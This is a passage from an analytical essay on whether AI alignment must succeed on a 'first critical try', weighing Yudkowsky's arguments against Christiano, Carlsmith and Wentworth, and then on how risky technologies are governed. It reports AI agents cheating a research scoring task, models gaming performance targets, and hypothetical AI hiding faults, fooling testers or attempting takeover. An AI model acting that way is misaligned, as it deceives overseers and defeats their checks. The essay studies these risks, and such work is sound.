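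Readers disputed this history. One cited the military historian Bret Devereaux, who says the Maginot Line was meant to channel a German attack through the Low Countries, where Allied armies could meet it. On his account, the fortifications largely served this purpose, and the Allies lost because they left the Ardennes weakly defended. Another noted that French war games had revealed this weakness and the high command had dismissed it. A third stressed German preparation, such as the glider troops who captured the fort of Eben-Emael with new explosives, though that fort was part of Belgium's defences, not the line.

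The corrections don't refute Yudkowsky's main point, since France still got no second try in 1940. But they suggest a different lesson about why France failed, because someone had found the flaw in advance and the people in charge did not act on it.

A more serious objection is that Germany also had only one try and succeeded, so having a single try does not make failure likely. An AI that attempted to take over might have only one try too, although people who defeated it might later face another such AI. Yudkowsky also picked failed projects as his examples. Both Viking landers reached the surface of Mars safely on NASA's first attempts to land there, and the first crew that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. His examples show that capable engineers can fail at such projects, but not how often they do.

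### Learning in small steps

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, replied to *AGI Ruin* within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, and thought AI had a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity. But he said Yudkowsky often confused the first point with the claim that nobody can learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never made that claim, and the text of *AGI Ruin* supports them. Christiano's other objections are more important, because they concern how much people can learn.

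He expects developers to keep training AI as it gradually becomes more capable, so their methods never have to work across one enormous jump in capability. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities for long. Training favours models that do impressive things, so before any AI can design a devastating weapon, people will have seen earlier AIs do something slightly less impressive. Those earlier AIs could also speed up alignment research, and in most fields it is much easier to check a good idea than to come up with one.

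Christiano also answers the argument about deception by saying that researchers can study deceptive AI in advance. If they solve that problem, they can go on to study the problems that deception would have hidden. If they fail, those other problems make no difference, because the deceptive AI will already have caused a disaster.

His own worry is about institutions. People usually fix technical problems because failures force them to, but companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment. He thinks this makes the problem "vastly harder" for institutions but not so much harder for science. The French high command's response to its war games illustrates this worry better than it illustrates Yudkowsky's.

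Small steps help only if most of them leave people able to recover from a mistake. Suppose that AI becomes superintelligent in 20 steps, and safety methods have a 95% chance of working at each step. The chance that they work at all 20 is 36%. But if AI can overpower humanity only in the last five steps, and developers notice and repair every earlier failure, the chance of avoiding disaster is 77%. If developers don't notice the earlier failures, most of that advantage disappears.

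Four years later, lc, a user of the forum LessWrong, compared the two essays with what had happened since. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* judges Christiano's predictions to be the more accurate. For GPT-5.4, developers needed only methods that had worked on the model just before it, not methods designed for GPT-3. No sharp jump in capability had occurred by the spring of 2026, even though companies were using AI heavily in their own research. Christiano had also anticipated that developers would train AI on many short tasks and combine the resulting skills in larger projects.

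Commenters thought this gave Christiano too much credit. One recalled that Christiano had lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and the Mathematical Olympiad, and had recently told the commenter that he put only a 40% chance on a slow takeoff, which he defines as the economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. Another argued that danger could rise suddenly even if capability rose steadily. Safety methods might seem adequate for several versions of a model and then fail on the next because it was the first able to fool its testers. A steady record is weak evidence against that possibility. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past also makes it less certain that progress will come in small steps.

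### Can people avoid a critical try?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that talk of a "first critical try" needs to be more precise. Drinking from a bottle of water is a critical try in the sense that, if the water were poisoned, the drinker would not survive to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this because the water is almost certainly safe. A critical try is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely, and people can sometimes make failure unlikely by practising on similar problems at lower stakes, as NASA did before the Moon landing.

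Carlsmith ties the idea to what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. He distinguishes four ways AI could have this advantage.

| Who could overpower humanity | What a disaster would require | How people might prevent the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system | That system tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
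| Several systems working together | All of them choose to cooperate in a takeover | Rely less on AI to restrain other AI, or keep the systems from coordinating |
| Several systems acting separately within a short time | Many seek power at nearly the same time | Difficult, because blocking communication is not enough |
| Several systems acting separately over a long time | People fail to stop them one by one | Notice each case and recover before the next |

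He thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI system could ever take over. If they succeeded, one misaligned system would be dangerous but not fatal, and they could learn from its failure. But people would probably need AI to restrain AI. For example, a company might need a superintelligent defender to stop a superintelligent hacker. As people hand over more of this work, the AI systems together become able to overpower them, even if none could do it alone. Systems that never communicate might still act at the same time, for example because a war gave them all an opportunity.

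In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that the plan to balance AI systems against each other would fail because superintelligent systems could cooperate with one another and would have no reason to include humans. He adds that the plan must itself work the first time. This is a fair point about the plan as a whole, but the plan could still reduce the risk. A takeover that requires ten differently built systems to turn against humanity may be much less likely than one that requires a single system, unless all ten have the same flaw.

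Succeeding once would not end the problem, because developers would keep building more powerful systems. If each of 50 systems had an independent 1% chance of causing a final disaster, the total risk would be about 40%. Carlsmith's later *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the most fundamental difficulty as "generalization without room for mistakes". This emphasises whether good behaviour carries over to new conditions, rather than a single moment.

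### When training hides the problem

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and change it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that if this process works for AI, humanity will probably survive anyway, so researchers should concentrate on cases where it fails. The process can fail even without a sudden jump in capability.

Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers may fix some errors, but they can also make the software fail silently. The dashboard then shows fewer errors, while customers have as much trouble as before. He thinks that training AI on human ratings has the same effect, because it rewards behaviour that looks good to raters. The training removes the faults they notice and leaves, or even encourages, the ones they miss.

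People may also not know what to look for. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to build in a garage. The generator works, and the owner publishes the design without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Expert advice helps only people who can check it. A medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder would have needed a dangerous experiment to tell whether a warning about an explosive powder was correct or nonsense. Some harms also take a long time to appear. A short laboratory test of leaded petrol would have shown that engines ran more smoothly, but not what decades of exposure to lead would do to people.

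Critics object that Wentworth treats trial and error as either working or failing, when it can work to different degrees. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which raters can see 80. Training removes 72 of these and teaches the model to conceal the other 8. The model now has 28 faults instead of 100, which is a large improvement. But all 28 are hidden, compared with 20 before, so the raters have no visible faults left to learn from. Whether the training was worthwhile depends on how dangerous the hidden faults are and whether another method can find them.

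Wentworth replied that companies will fix visible faults without alignment researchers, because their customers complain. Extra research would then matter only if ordinary commercial effort fell just short of what was needed, which he considers very unlikely. His critics think such cases are common. Researchers might find a failure years before customers would, which could leave time to develop a better method. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o partly supports both views. Training on users' ratings helped produce the flattery, and users' complaints then exposed it, but complaints would not have exposed a fault that users never saw.

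### Finality, tries and transfer

The argument is easier to assess if we separate three quantities: the chance that a failure would be final, the number of informative tries beforehand, and how well their lessons transfer to stronger AI. Suppose an AI design starts with one serious flaw. Each of n earlier tries has a chance q of leading to a fix, the fix has a chance t of still working on the stronger AI, and a failure there has a chance f of being final. The risk of a final disaster is then

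f × [1 − t × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)]

The table shows the result if each try has a 20% chance of leading to a fix.

| Informative tries | Chance that the fix transfers | Risk if 80% of failures are final | Risk if 20% of failures are final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 32% | 8% |
| 20 | 90% | 9% | 2% |
| 5 | 30% | 64% | 16% |
| 20 | 30% | 56% | 14% |

When lessons transfer well, going from 5 tries to 20 cuts the risk by more than two-thirds. When they transfer badly, the extra tries hardly help, and even unlimited tries could not lower the risk below 56%. These figures assume that the fixes either all transfer or all fail together. If each fix had an independent 30% chance of transferring, 20 tries would lower the risk to 23%, which is a reason to develop methods that would fail for different reasons. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the risk depends on whether lessons transfer.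 Neither the fact that there is one critical try nor the fact that people can learn from earlier AI is therefore enough to settle whether Yudkowsky's conclusion is right.

When Yudkowsky argues that failure would be final, he has in mind AI that competently pursues the wrong goal. A reader of his 2026 essay pointed out that AI may instead fail by gaming its training or making clumsy mistakes, and that people could survive many such failures. Lawfare's discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, also treats it as an open question whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

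Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied which kind of failure is more common. They usually gave models each task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is high if a model keeps making the same mistake, and variance is high if its results differ from one run to the next. The researchers called variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini on programming and on questions about science and safety. The models' errors were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady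 pursuit of a bad goal.

That would be good news about finality, but the measure can't show whether it is true. On a single pass-or-fail test, a model that fails with probability p has an error-incoherence of 1 − p. A model that fails 10% of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 90%, whether its failures are random or deliberate.

The number of informative tries is also hard to count. Running one model a million times teaches people a lot about that model but may teach them little about the next. Barak, in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, expects gradual progress to bring many accidents before any AI could kill everyone, which would give people more than one chance to get it right. A commenter on Barak's post suggests that an AI might attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of success because it expected newer models to replace it. A failed attempt would be extremely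 informative. But the commenter adds that an AI with a 95% chance of winning would still be in a new situation. If AI speeds up research, people may also have less time to learn from one model before the next arrives.

### Do safety findings carry over to stronger models?

Of the three quantities, transfer is the easiest to study now. Researchers have tested whether a weaker AI can train a stronger one, whether larger models behave better, and whether good behaviour extends to new situations.

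In weak-to-strong experiments, a small model plays the part of human supervisors and a larger one plays the part of a superintelligence. Researchers measure the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (score achieved − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model could score 80% when trained on correct answers, then a strong model that scores 75% when trained on the weak model's answers has a PGR of 0.75.

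Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine Claude agents look for better training methods. On a task of judging chat responses, two human researchers had reached a PGR (performance gap recovered) of 0.23 after seven days. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked on mathematics (PGR 0.94) and less well on programming (0.47). Another method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming performance worse.

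The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues it had scored 0.78 on the original task, while another had scored 0.97. They suspect they drew out the larger model's knowledge poorly, because they tried only a simple choice between two answers. This single failure is weak evidence about the agents' methods in general. Still, Yudkowsky's argument predicts this kind of failure, and the two models differ far less than today's AI and a superintelligence would.

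The agents' success also gives Christiano some support, because AI produced useful alignment research long before it could take over the world. But a computer could score this research, and the agents sometimes tried to cheat. One ignored the weak model's supervision and chose the most common answer to a mathematics problem, because that answer was usually right. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. Checking would be much harder if nobody knew the correct answers.

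*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that alignment improved more when the supervising model and the stronger model were closer in size. This favours small steps from one model to the next, and suggests that humans would struggle to supervise AI far above their own level. These experiments also don't test deception, since the stronger model isn't trying to mislead its supervisor.

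Larger models are not consistently better or worse behaved. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared smaller and larger models in two families, under pressure to meet performance targets. The larger models behaved better in one family and worse in the other. Greater ability sometimes helped a model find a way to game the target, and sometimes helped it see why the shortcut was unsafe and report honestly that it had missed the target. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) found that below a critical size, models that reasoned better were less truthful, while above that size reasoning and truthfulness improved together. This is encouraging for larger models, but anyone who had studied only the small ones would have predicted the opposite.

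Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, shows mathematically how small models can mislead. Suppose the effort needed to keep a model safe is the sum of two parts, one growing slowly with its size N and one growing quickly:

effort = 10 × N^0.5 + 0.01 × N^1.5

At N = 1, the fast-growing part is only 0.1% of the total. Someone who measured the effort at sizes 1 and 10 and extended the trend would predict about 1,040 at size 10,000, but the true figure is 11,000. Canale proves that trends fitted to small models underestimate growth at large sizes whenever the effort is a sum of this kind, but does not claim that current frontier models fit the pattern.

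Training can also fail to carry over to new situations even when the model's size stays the same. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it worked as an agent. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examined an extra stage of training meant to give models good motives before developers teach them specific behaviour. This stage helped under favourable conditions, but its effects extended inconsistently to behaviour the researchers had not demonstrated, and a small amount of conflicting data later in training could override them. Most of these tests used a single simple setting and one training run for each condition, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

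The evidence so far counts against assuming that safety methods will transfer automatically. But some methods did transfer and some larger models behaved better, which is hard to reconcile with near certainty that the methods will fail to transfer. None of these studies covers the change that worries Yudkowsky most, from AI that could not win a conflict with humanity to AI that could.

### What would change each side's mind

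Suppose an optimist thinks a safety method has a 90% chance of working on each new generation of models, and a pessimist thinks 70%. Ten successes in a row would be about 12 times as probable if the optimist is right than if the pessimist is. But if the pessimist instead expects every method to work until AI can overpower humanity, and to fail after that, both predict ten successes before that point, and observing them doesn't help show who is right.

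Barak complains that dividing history into "before" and "after" is anti-empirical, because defenders of the division can dismiss any encouraging result as coming from "before". This is a fair criticism of how some people argue, but it doesn't show that the division is false. If there were a real threshold, encouraging results from before it could be dismissed in the same way.

Pessimists could still say in advance which results would reassure them. A strong candidate is understanding models' inner workings well enough to predict, before training a much more capable model, how it will behave in a new kind of situation. A correct prediction would be most reassuring if the training gave the model a reason to hide its goals and other researchers had tried to make the prediction fail. Evidence that alignment methods keep working across an unusually large jump in capability would also help. For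 people who accept only part of Yudkowsky's argument, good evidence that no single AI could take over would make a failure seem less likely to be final.

Optimists should become more worried if a method that had worked for several generations of models suddenly failed, especially if researchers learned that the new model had deliberately passed their tests (models can already often recognise a test). They should also worry if a fault that training had removed came back in a more capable model, or if developers kept finding serious faults by accident rather than with the methods designed to find them. A failed takeover attempt would support both sides, because it would show that AI could want to take over and that people had survived long enough to learn from it.

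## How should risky technologies be handled when mistakes cannot be undone?

People have to decide which AI systems to build and release before they know whether the optimists or the pessimists are right. Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear power, pesticides and genetic engineering. Four accounts of how to handle it, written between 1979 and 2002, differ mainly in how much they rely on learning from mistakes.

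### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood the other problems, they had built their towns around cars.

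Collingridge argued that people should prefer technologies whose faults they would discover quickly and could fix cheaply, and should keep alternatives available. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure.

Being able to stop a project early can cost extra. Suppose an electricity company can build one large power station for $1 billion or ten small ones for $120 million each. Building all ten costs $200 million more, but if demand turns out lower than expected, the company can stop after three and spend only $360 million. The small stations are cheaper on average if the chance of low demand is more than about 24%.

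The dilemma does not apply to every technology, because knowledge and control do not always change together over time. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends considering the two separately to see which technologies will be hardest to manage. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, although hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies even on the first day. A more serious objection is that a technology being easy to correct helps only if someone is still able to correct it after the first bad mistake.

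### The case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought people had become too afraid of mistakes. Wildavsky (1979) attacked the idea that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against harm in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to a scientific magazine written four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began. He argued that people who must know how something will turn out can't do anything new, and that the steam engine could never have met that requirement. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because people have used the early ones.

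Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, preventing dangers before they occur, with resilience, the ability to recover from them afterwards. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he argued that resilience is usually better, partly because prevention can also harm people. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year but has a 5% chance of a hidden defect that would kill 5,000 people before doctors stopped using it. A year of testing that was certain to reveal any defect would prevent 250 deaths on average. But there is a 95% chance that the drug is sound, so the delay would also lead to 950 more deaths on average.

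Extra precautions can make a technology more dangerous. Wildavsky and Nichols warned in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that one safety system in a reactor may interfere with another.

Critics have questioned parts of this case. Wildavsky argued that risk-taking makes societies richer and that richer societies are safer. A mostly sympathetic review, the Cato Institute's *Searching for Safety*, agreed that this was true on average but doubted that further wealth still had the same effect. Utah, for example, was poorer than Nevada but had a much higher life expectancy. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), the sociologist James Short objected that errors often harm people who do not gain from the technology, and that companies may have short-term reasons not to learn from errors.

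Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice" holds that a system stays safe as a whole because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. When one restaurant poisons its customers, others can learn from it. This doesn't work if a single failure can destroy the whole system. According to Short, Wildavsky would favour anticipation only if people could both predict a danger and know what to do about it. An unfamiliar technology that might kill everyone fails both conditions, so following them would mean relying on resilience in a case where nobody could recover. Wildavsky did agree that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it came to dominate the energy industry.

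### Cautious trials

In *Averting Catastrophe*, first published in 1986, Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse (1988) tried to explain why civilian technologies had not caused a catastrophe in the United States. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and global warming. They had expected to find that regulators had regulated badly, but came to think that the regulators' methods were surprisingly intelligent.

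They argued that trial and error works well if the effects of mistakes are bearable and clear feedback arrives fairly soon. Pesticides partly met these conditions. Beekeepers noticed in the 1870s that sprays were killing their bees, and by the 1890s experts were telling farmers to wait until their trees had finished blossoming. But it took about 25 years to gather persuasive evidence of DDT's harm.

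When the two conditions don't hold, regulators can try to create them. Morone and Woodhouse recommend first limiting the worst possible damage, with precautions that assume the danger is greater than it probably is. They then recommend testing the most important uncertainties, watching for mistakes, and tightening or relaxing the precautions as regulators learn. In the early 1950s, for example, engineers feared that boiling water would make a reactor unstable. They deliberately let the water boil in small experimental reactors and found that the reactors stayed stable. Companies went on to build commercial boiling-water reactors.

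If feedback would come too late, people can also try several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, worked on several methods of enriching uranium at the same time, because waiting for one to fail before starting on the next would have taken too long.

One doubt about this account is that the United States may simply have been lucky. In the review *And Grappling With Its Risks*, Lowrance recalled the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, the Chernobyl accident and the loss of Challenger, all within about 18 months. None of these counted against the record the book set out to explain, which covered only dangers in the United States that might kill thousands of people a year. Bhopal and Chernobyl were abroad, and the Challenger accident killed seven people. Morone and Woodhouse also acknowledged that their approach had trouble with the atmosphere,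 where nobody can contain the damage or run a realistic test. They thought harm to the ozone layer might be somewhat less than scientists had first expected, and that international action was "improbable". The book was too optimistic about the damage, since British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. It was also too pessimistic about international action, since governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut the chemicals responsible.

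### When nobody could learn from the error

Existential risks threaten to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that trial and error can't work for them, because there would be no opportunity to learn from the first such disaster. People's instincts and institutions developed in response to dangers that humanity survived, so they may be poor guides to existential risks. He concluded that people need to foresee these risks and pay for prevention before anything goes wrong. The argument that there is only one chance to get superintelligence right applies this reasoning to AI.

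Foresight, however, gets no feedback either. Wildavsky had already pointed out that possible evils are endless compared with those that have occurred. Someone with a good imagination can describe how almost any new technology could end the world, and a society that acted on every such story would stop inventing things. That could also be a catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition, since his list of existential risks includes a misguided world government that permanently halts technological progress.

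This objection means people have to judge which stories to believe and choose precautions they can lift if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but it doesn't make trial and error any safer.

### The value of waiting

Economists have worked out when it is better to delay an irreversible choice. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land. People can develop preserved land later, but they can't restore the wilderness once they have built on it. If they may learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra benefit, called quasi-option value, because they can still act on what they learn. According to the OECD, this value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather new information.

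Suppose a technology yields 10 if it is safe and loses 60 if it is not, and has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Launching it at once is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

Waiting for a perfect test costs 2, but the developer then launches only if the technology is safe:

0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7

Most tests are imperfect. If the test catches a share d of unsafe technologies and never gives a false alarm, waiting is worth

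0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 × (1 − d) − 2 = 1 + 6d

This is more than 3 only if d is more than one-third. If detection rates for planted flaws also held for natural ones, the automated auditor that found a planted goal in an AI model 13% of the time would not justify the wait, but the combined system that found it 42% of the time would. False alarms raise the threshold, so a test that also rejected 20% of safe technologies would have to catch more than 63% of unsafe ones.

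If the possible loss is much larger, it may be best not to launch at all. If an unsafe technology would lose 600 instead of 60, launching immediately would have an expected value of −51. Waiting for the test would be better than abandoning the technology only if the test caught more than 88% of unsafe cases.

All these results assume that waiting brings information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher considered cases where information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. Wildavsky's argument concerns the opposite case, where people learn mainly by using a technology. Waiting without learning only delays any benefits. A small trial may then be the best option, as long as any harm also stays small.

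The table compares the choices in the original example. The trial is a tenth of full size, takes as long as the test, and reveals whether the technology is safe.

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Never launch | 0 |
| Launch at once | 3 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then launch | 1 |
| Wait for a test that catches half of unsafe cases | 4 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 7 |
| Run a small trial that can do a tenth of the harm | 7.3 |
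| Run a small trial that can do all of the harm | 1.9 |

The small trial is the best choice in the table if its harm stays in proportion to its size, but it is worse than launching immediately if the harm doesn't. This difference explains much of the disagreement between Wildavsky and Bostrom, since Wildavsky was mostly considering trials whose damage stays local.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

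In the summer of 1942, physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller suggested that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was extremely unlikely, and the project went on. The first bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945.

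Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in a report the following year. Fusion can spread through the air only if it produces energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. Even with generous assumptions about how readily nitrogen would react, they found that the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. The losses were only about 1.6 times the gains at the closest point, but that was at a temperature far beyond what the planned bombs could reach. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

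The physicists couldn't test a smaller version of the disaster, but they had a well-developed theory that let them set a limit on the reaction. Such a limit is more convincing than a list of possible accidents and their probabilities, because a list may leave something out. The argument was weaker because only a few people had checked it, in secret. Physicists of similar ability later made a serious mistake about a different nuclear reaction. They assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing to the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted.

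The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, had decided to go ahead only if the chance of destroying the Earth was below about three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size amounts to about 6,900 expected deaths, even without counting future generations. Bethe later objected that there had been no such probability because igniting the atmosphere was impossible.

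If Bethe was right, the world would have survived even if nobody had done the calculation. Survival therefore supports the physicists' conclusion about nitrogen, but it does not show that their checks were good enough. Bostrom still counts the first test as an existential risk, because a risk depends on what people know at the time. By that standard, the calculation is the main reason to think the decision was defensible. A second team working independently would have made the decision easier to defend.

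### The Asilomar conference

Biologists had less theory to guide them when they learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that altered bacteria would escape and cause new diseases. In July 1974 a group of prominent researchers asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to discuss how the work could safely resume.

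Morone and Woodhouse describe how rules issued by the US National Institutes of Health in 1976 initially banned six classes of experiment, including any that deliberately released altered organisms. Riskier permitted experiments required laboratories with air locks and showers. They also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside, so that any that escaped would probably die.

Researchers then tested their fears. They fed volunteers up to ten billion bacteria of a common laboratory strain, and all the bacteria died within days. They also checked 64 laboratory workers for two years and never found the strain in their stools. In a worst-case experiment, they tried to make a dangerous organism by putting a virus's DNA into bacteria, then gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and it did so less often than the virus alone. NIH relaxed its rules four times between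 1978 and 1982.

Morone and Woodhouse considered this the closest any of their cases came to the ideal. The biologists could test their fears piece by piece, while the physicists had to rely on calculation. But a few scientists found the tests less reassuring because the one successful infection had used a route that did not exist before gene splicing. NIH was also funding the research it regulated, and scientists had a professional interest in ending the controversy.

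By the mid-1980s, researchers had done thousands of experiments without known harm to health. By the rule of three, 10,000 harmless experiments would rule out only an accident rate above 3 in 10,000. The clean record also can't show that the precautions were necessary, because if the bacteria were harmless, the record would have been the same without them. The tests are better evidence that the caution was sensible, because they could have gone badly, and the rules would already have been in place if they had.

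The record is also limited to accidents. Participants at Asilomar set aside the question of biological weapons, and in the same decade the Soviet Union began a secret programme to develop them using genetic engineering.

### Staged release

AI developers do something similar when they release a new model to a few users first. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and let them use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

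In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This gives some support to Anthropic's caution, but doesn't show how many attacks the delay prevented.

The delay let Anthropic learn from real use while it could still withdraw the model, as Collingridge recommended, and gave defenders time to repair their systems. If they fixed a tenth of the remaining weaknesses each week, about 43% would be left after eight weeks. Another two months would reduce this to 19%, but if a competitor released a similar model in the meantime, attackers could exploit the weaknesses that were still unfixed.

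Staged release works best against misuse by customers. It helps less if the danger comes from the model itself, because a company's own staff usually use a model before any customer does. The people given early access may also differ from later users. Security experts will find different problems than teenagers will, so a developer can't assume that few problems in the trial means few problems after launch.

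### Thresholds for stronger safeguards

Developers have also promised to strengthen their safeguards when a model reaches a specified level of ability. Anthropic, for example, has one threshold for AI that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. These commitments resemble the NIH rules, which required stronger containment for more dangerous experiments. They also make it harder for a company to lower its estimate of the danger once it has an impressive new model.

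A threshold is useful only if developers test for it in time. If an ability doubles every four months and a company tests for it every six months, the ability can grow by a factor of 2.8 between tests, so the company should act when a model reaches about a third of the dangerous level. Even this margin would be too small if the ability appeared suddenly.

Governments have mostly used a cruder measure, the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The United States required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but later revoked the requirement. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that these rules don't count computing used after training. A model trained with a hundredth as much computing as another may match its ability by reasoning for longer or trying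 a problem many times. Ansari still considers the thresholds useful for deciding which models to examine first.

### Pauses and competition

A stricter commitment is to stop if safeguards fall behind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. In November, organisers of a critical statement from the Center for AI Safety cited this decision as one reason for calling Anthropic unsafe.

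The best argument for dropping the commitment is that pausing alone may achieve little. In the earlier example, waiting for a perfect test was worth 7 and launching at once was worth 3. Now suppose there is a chance r that a competitor launches an untested version during the wait. If we count everyone's gains and losses, waiting is worth

r × 3 + (1 − r) × 9 − 2 = 7 − 6r

Waiting is better only if r is below two-thirds. If the competitor is more careless and its version has a 20% chance of being unsafe, that version is worth −4, and waiting is better only if r is below about 31%.

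This calculation is generous to the company that wants to keep going, because it assumes that launching first would stop the competitor. If the competitor would launch an equally dangerous system anyway, pausing does not create the danger and may remove one source of it. Anyone arguing against a pause therefore has to show that the company makes other developers safer by staying at the frontier, or that leaving would put the most advanced AI in the hands of less careful developers.

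Competition was also foreseeable when Anthropic first published its safety policy in 2023. A promise that a company keeps only while it is easy to keep gives outsiders little protection. But keeping a promise that had become useless or harmful would also be a mistake. As a compromise, a company could agree to pause if its main competitors do the same. Companies would then need a way to check on each other. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state.

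### Would a ban be better?

Some politicians want a law that would stop all AI developers at once. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. An article in the magazine *Reason*, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), objected that the bill would cover systems people already use. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

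Collingridge's dilemma offers some support for acting early, because forbidding a system that nobody has built is easier than forbidding one that millions of people depend on. It also explains why legislators struggle to justify a ban before any harm has happened. As a middle course, a government could follow the example of the NIH rules by forbidding the most dangerous activities and lifting each ban as evidence accumulates. But the biologists knew which experiments would reassure them, whereas researchers disagree about what evidence would show that superintelligence was safe.

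People can also die because a technology is delayed. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine. A five-year ban would then result in five million more deaths, or about 0.06% of the eight billion people alive. If we count only those people and treat every death equally, the ban would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. Under the concerned experts' 20% estimate of an existential catastrophe, the ban would need to remove only about 1/320 of the risk, while under the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% it would need to remove more than half. The calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for delay, and the other benefits of AI, which would weaken it.

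A ban also has to reduce the risk rather than postpone it. A five-year ban would help if researchers used the time to improve their safety methods or governments used it to reach an agreement. It might do harm if companies stockpiled computer chips and then trained much more powerful models as soon as the ban ended, or if work moved to countries that ignored it.

### Limits of the nuclear analogy

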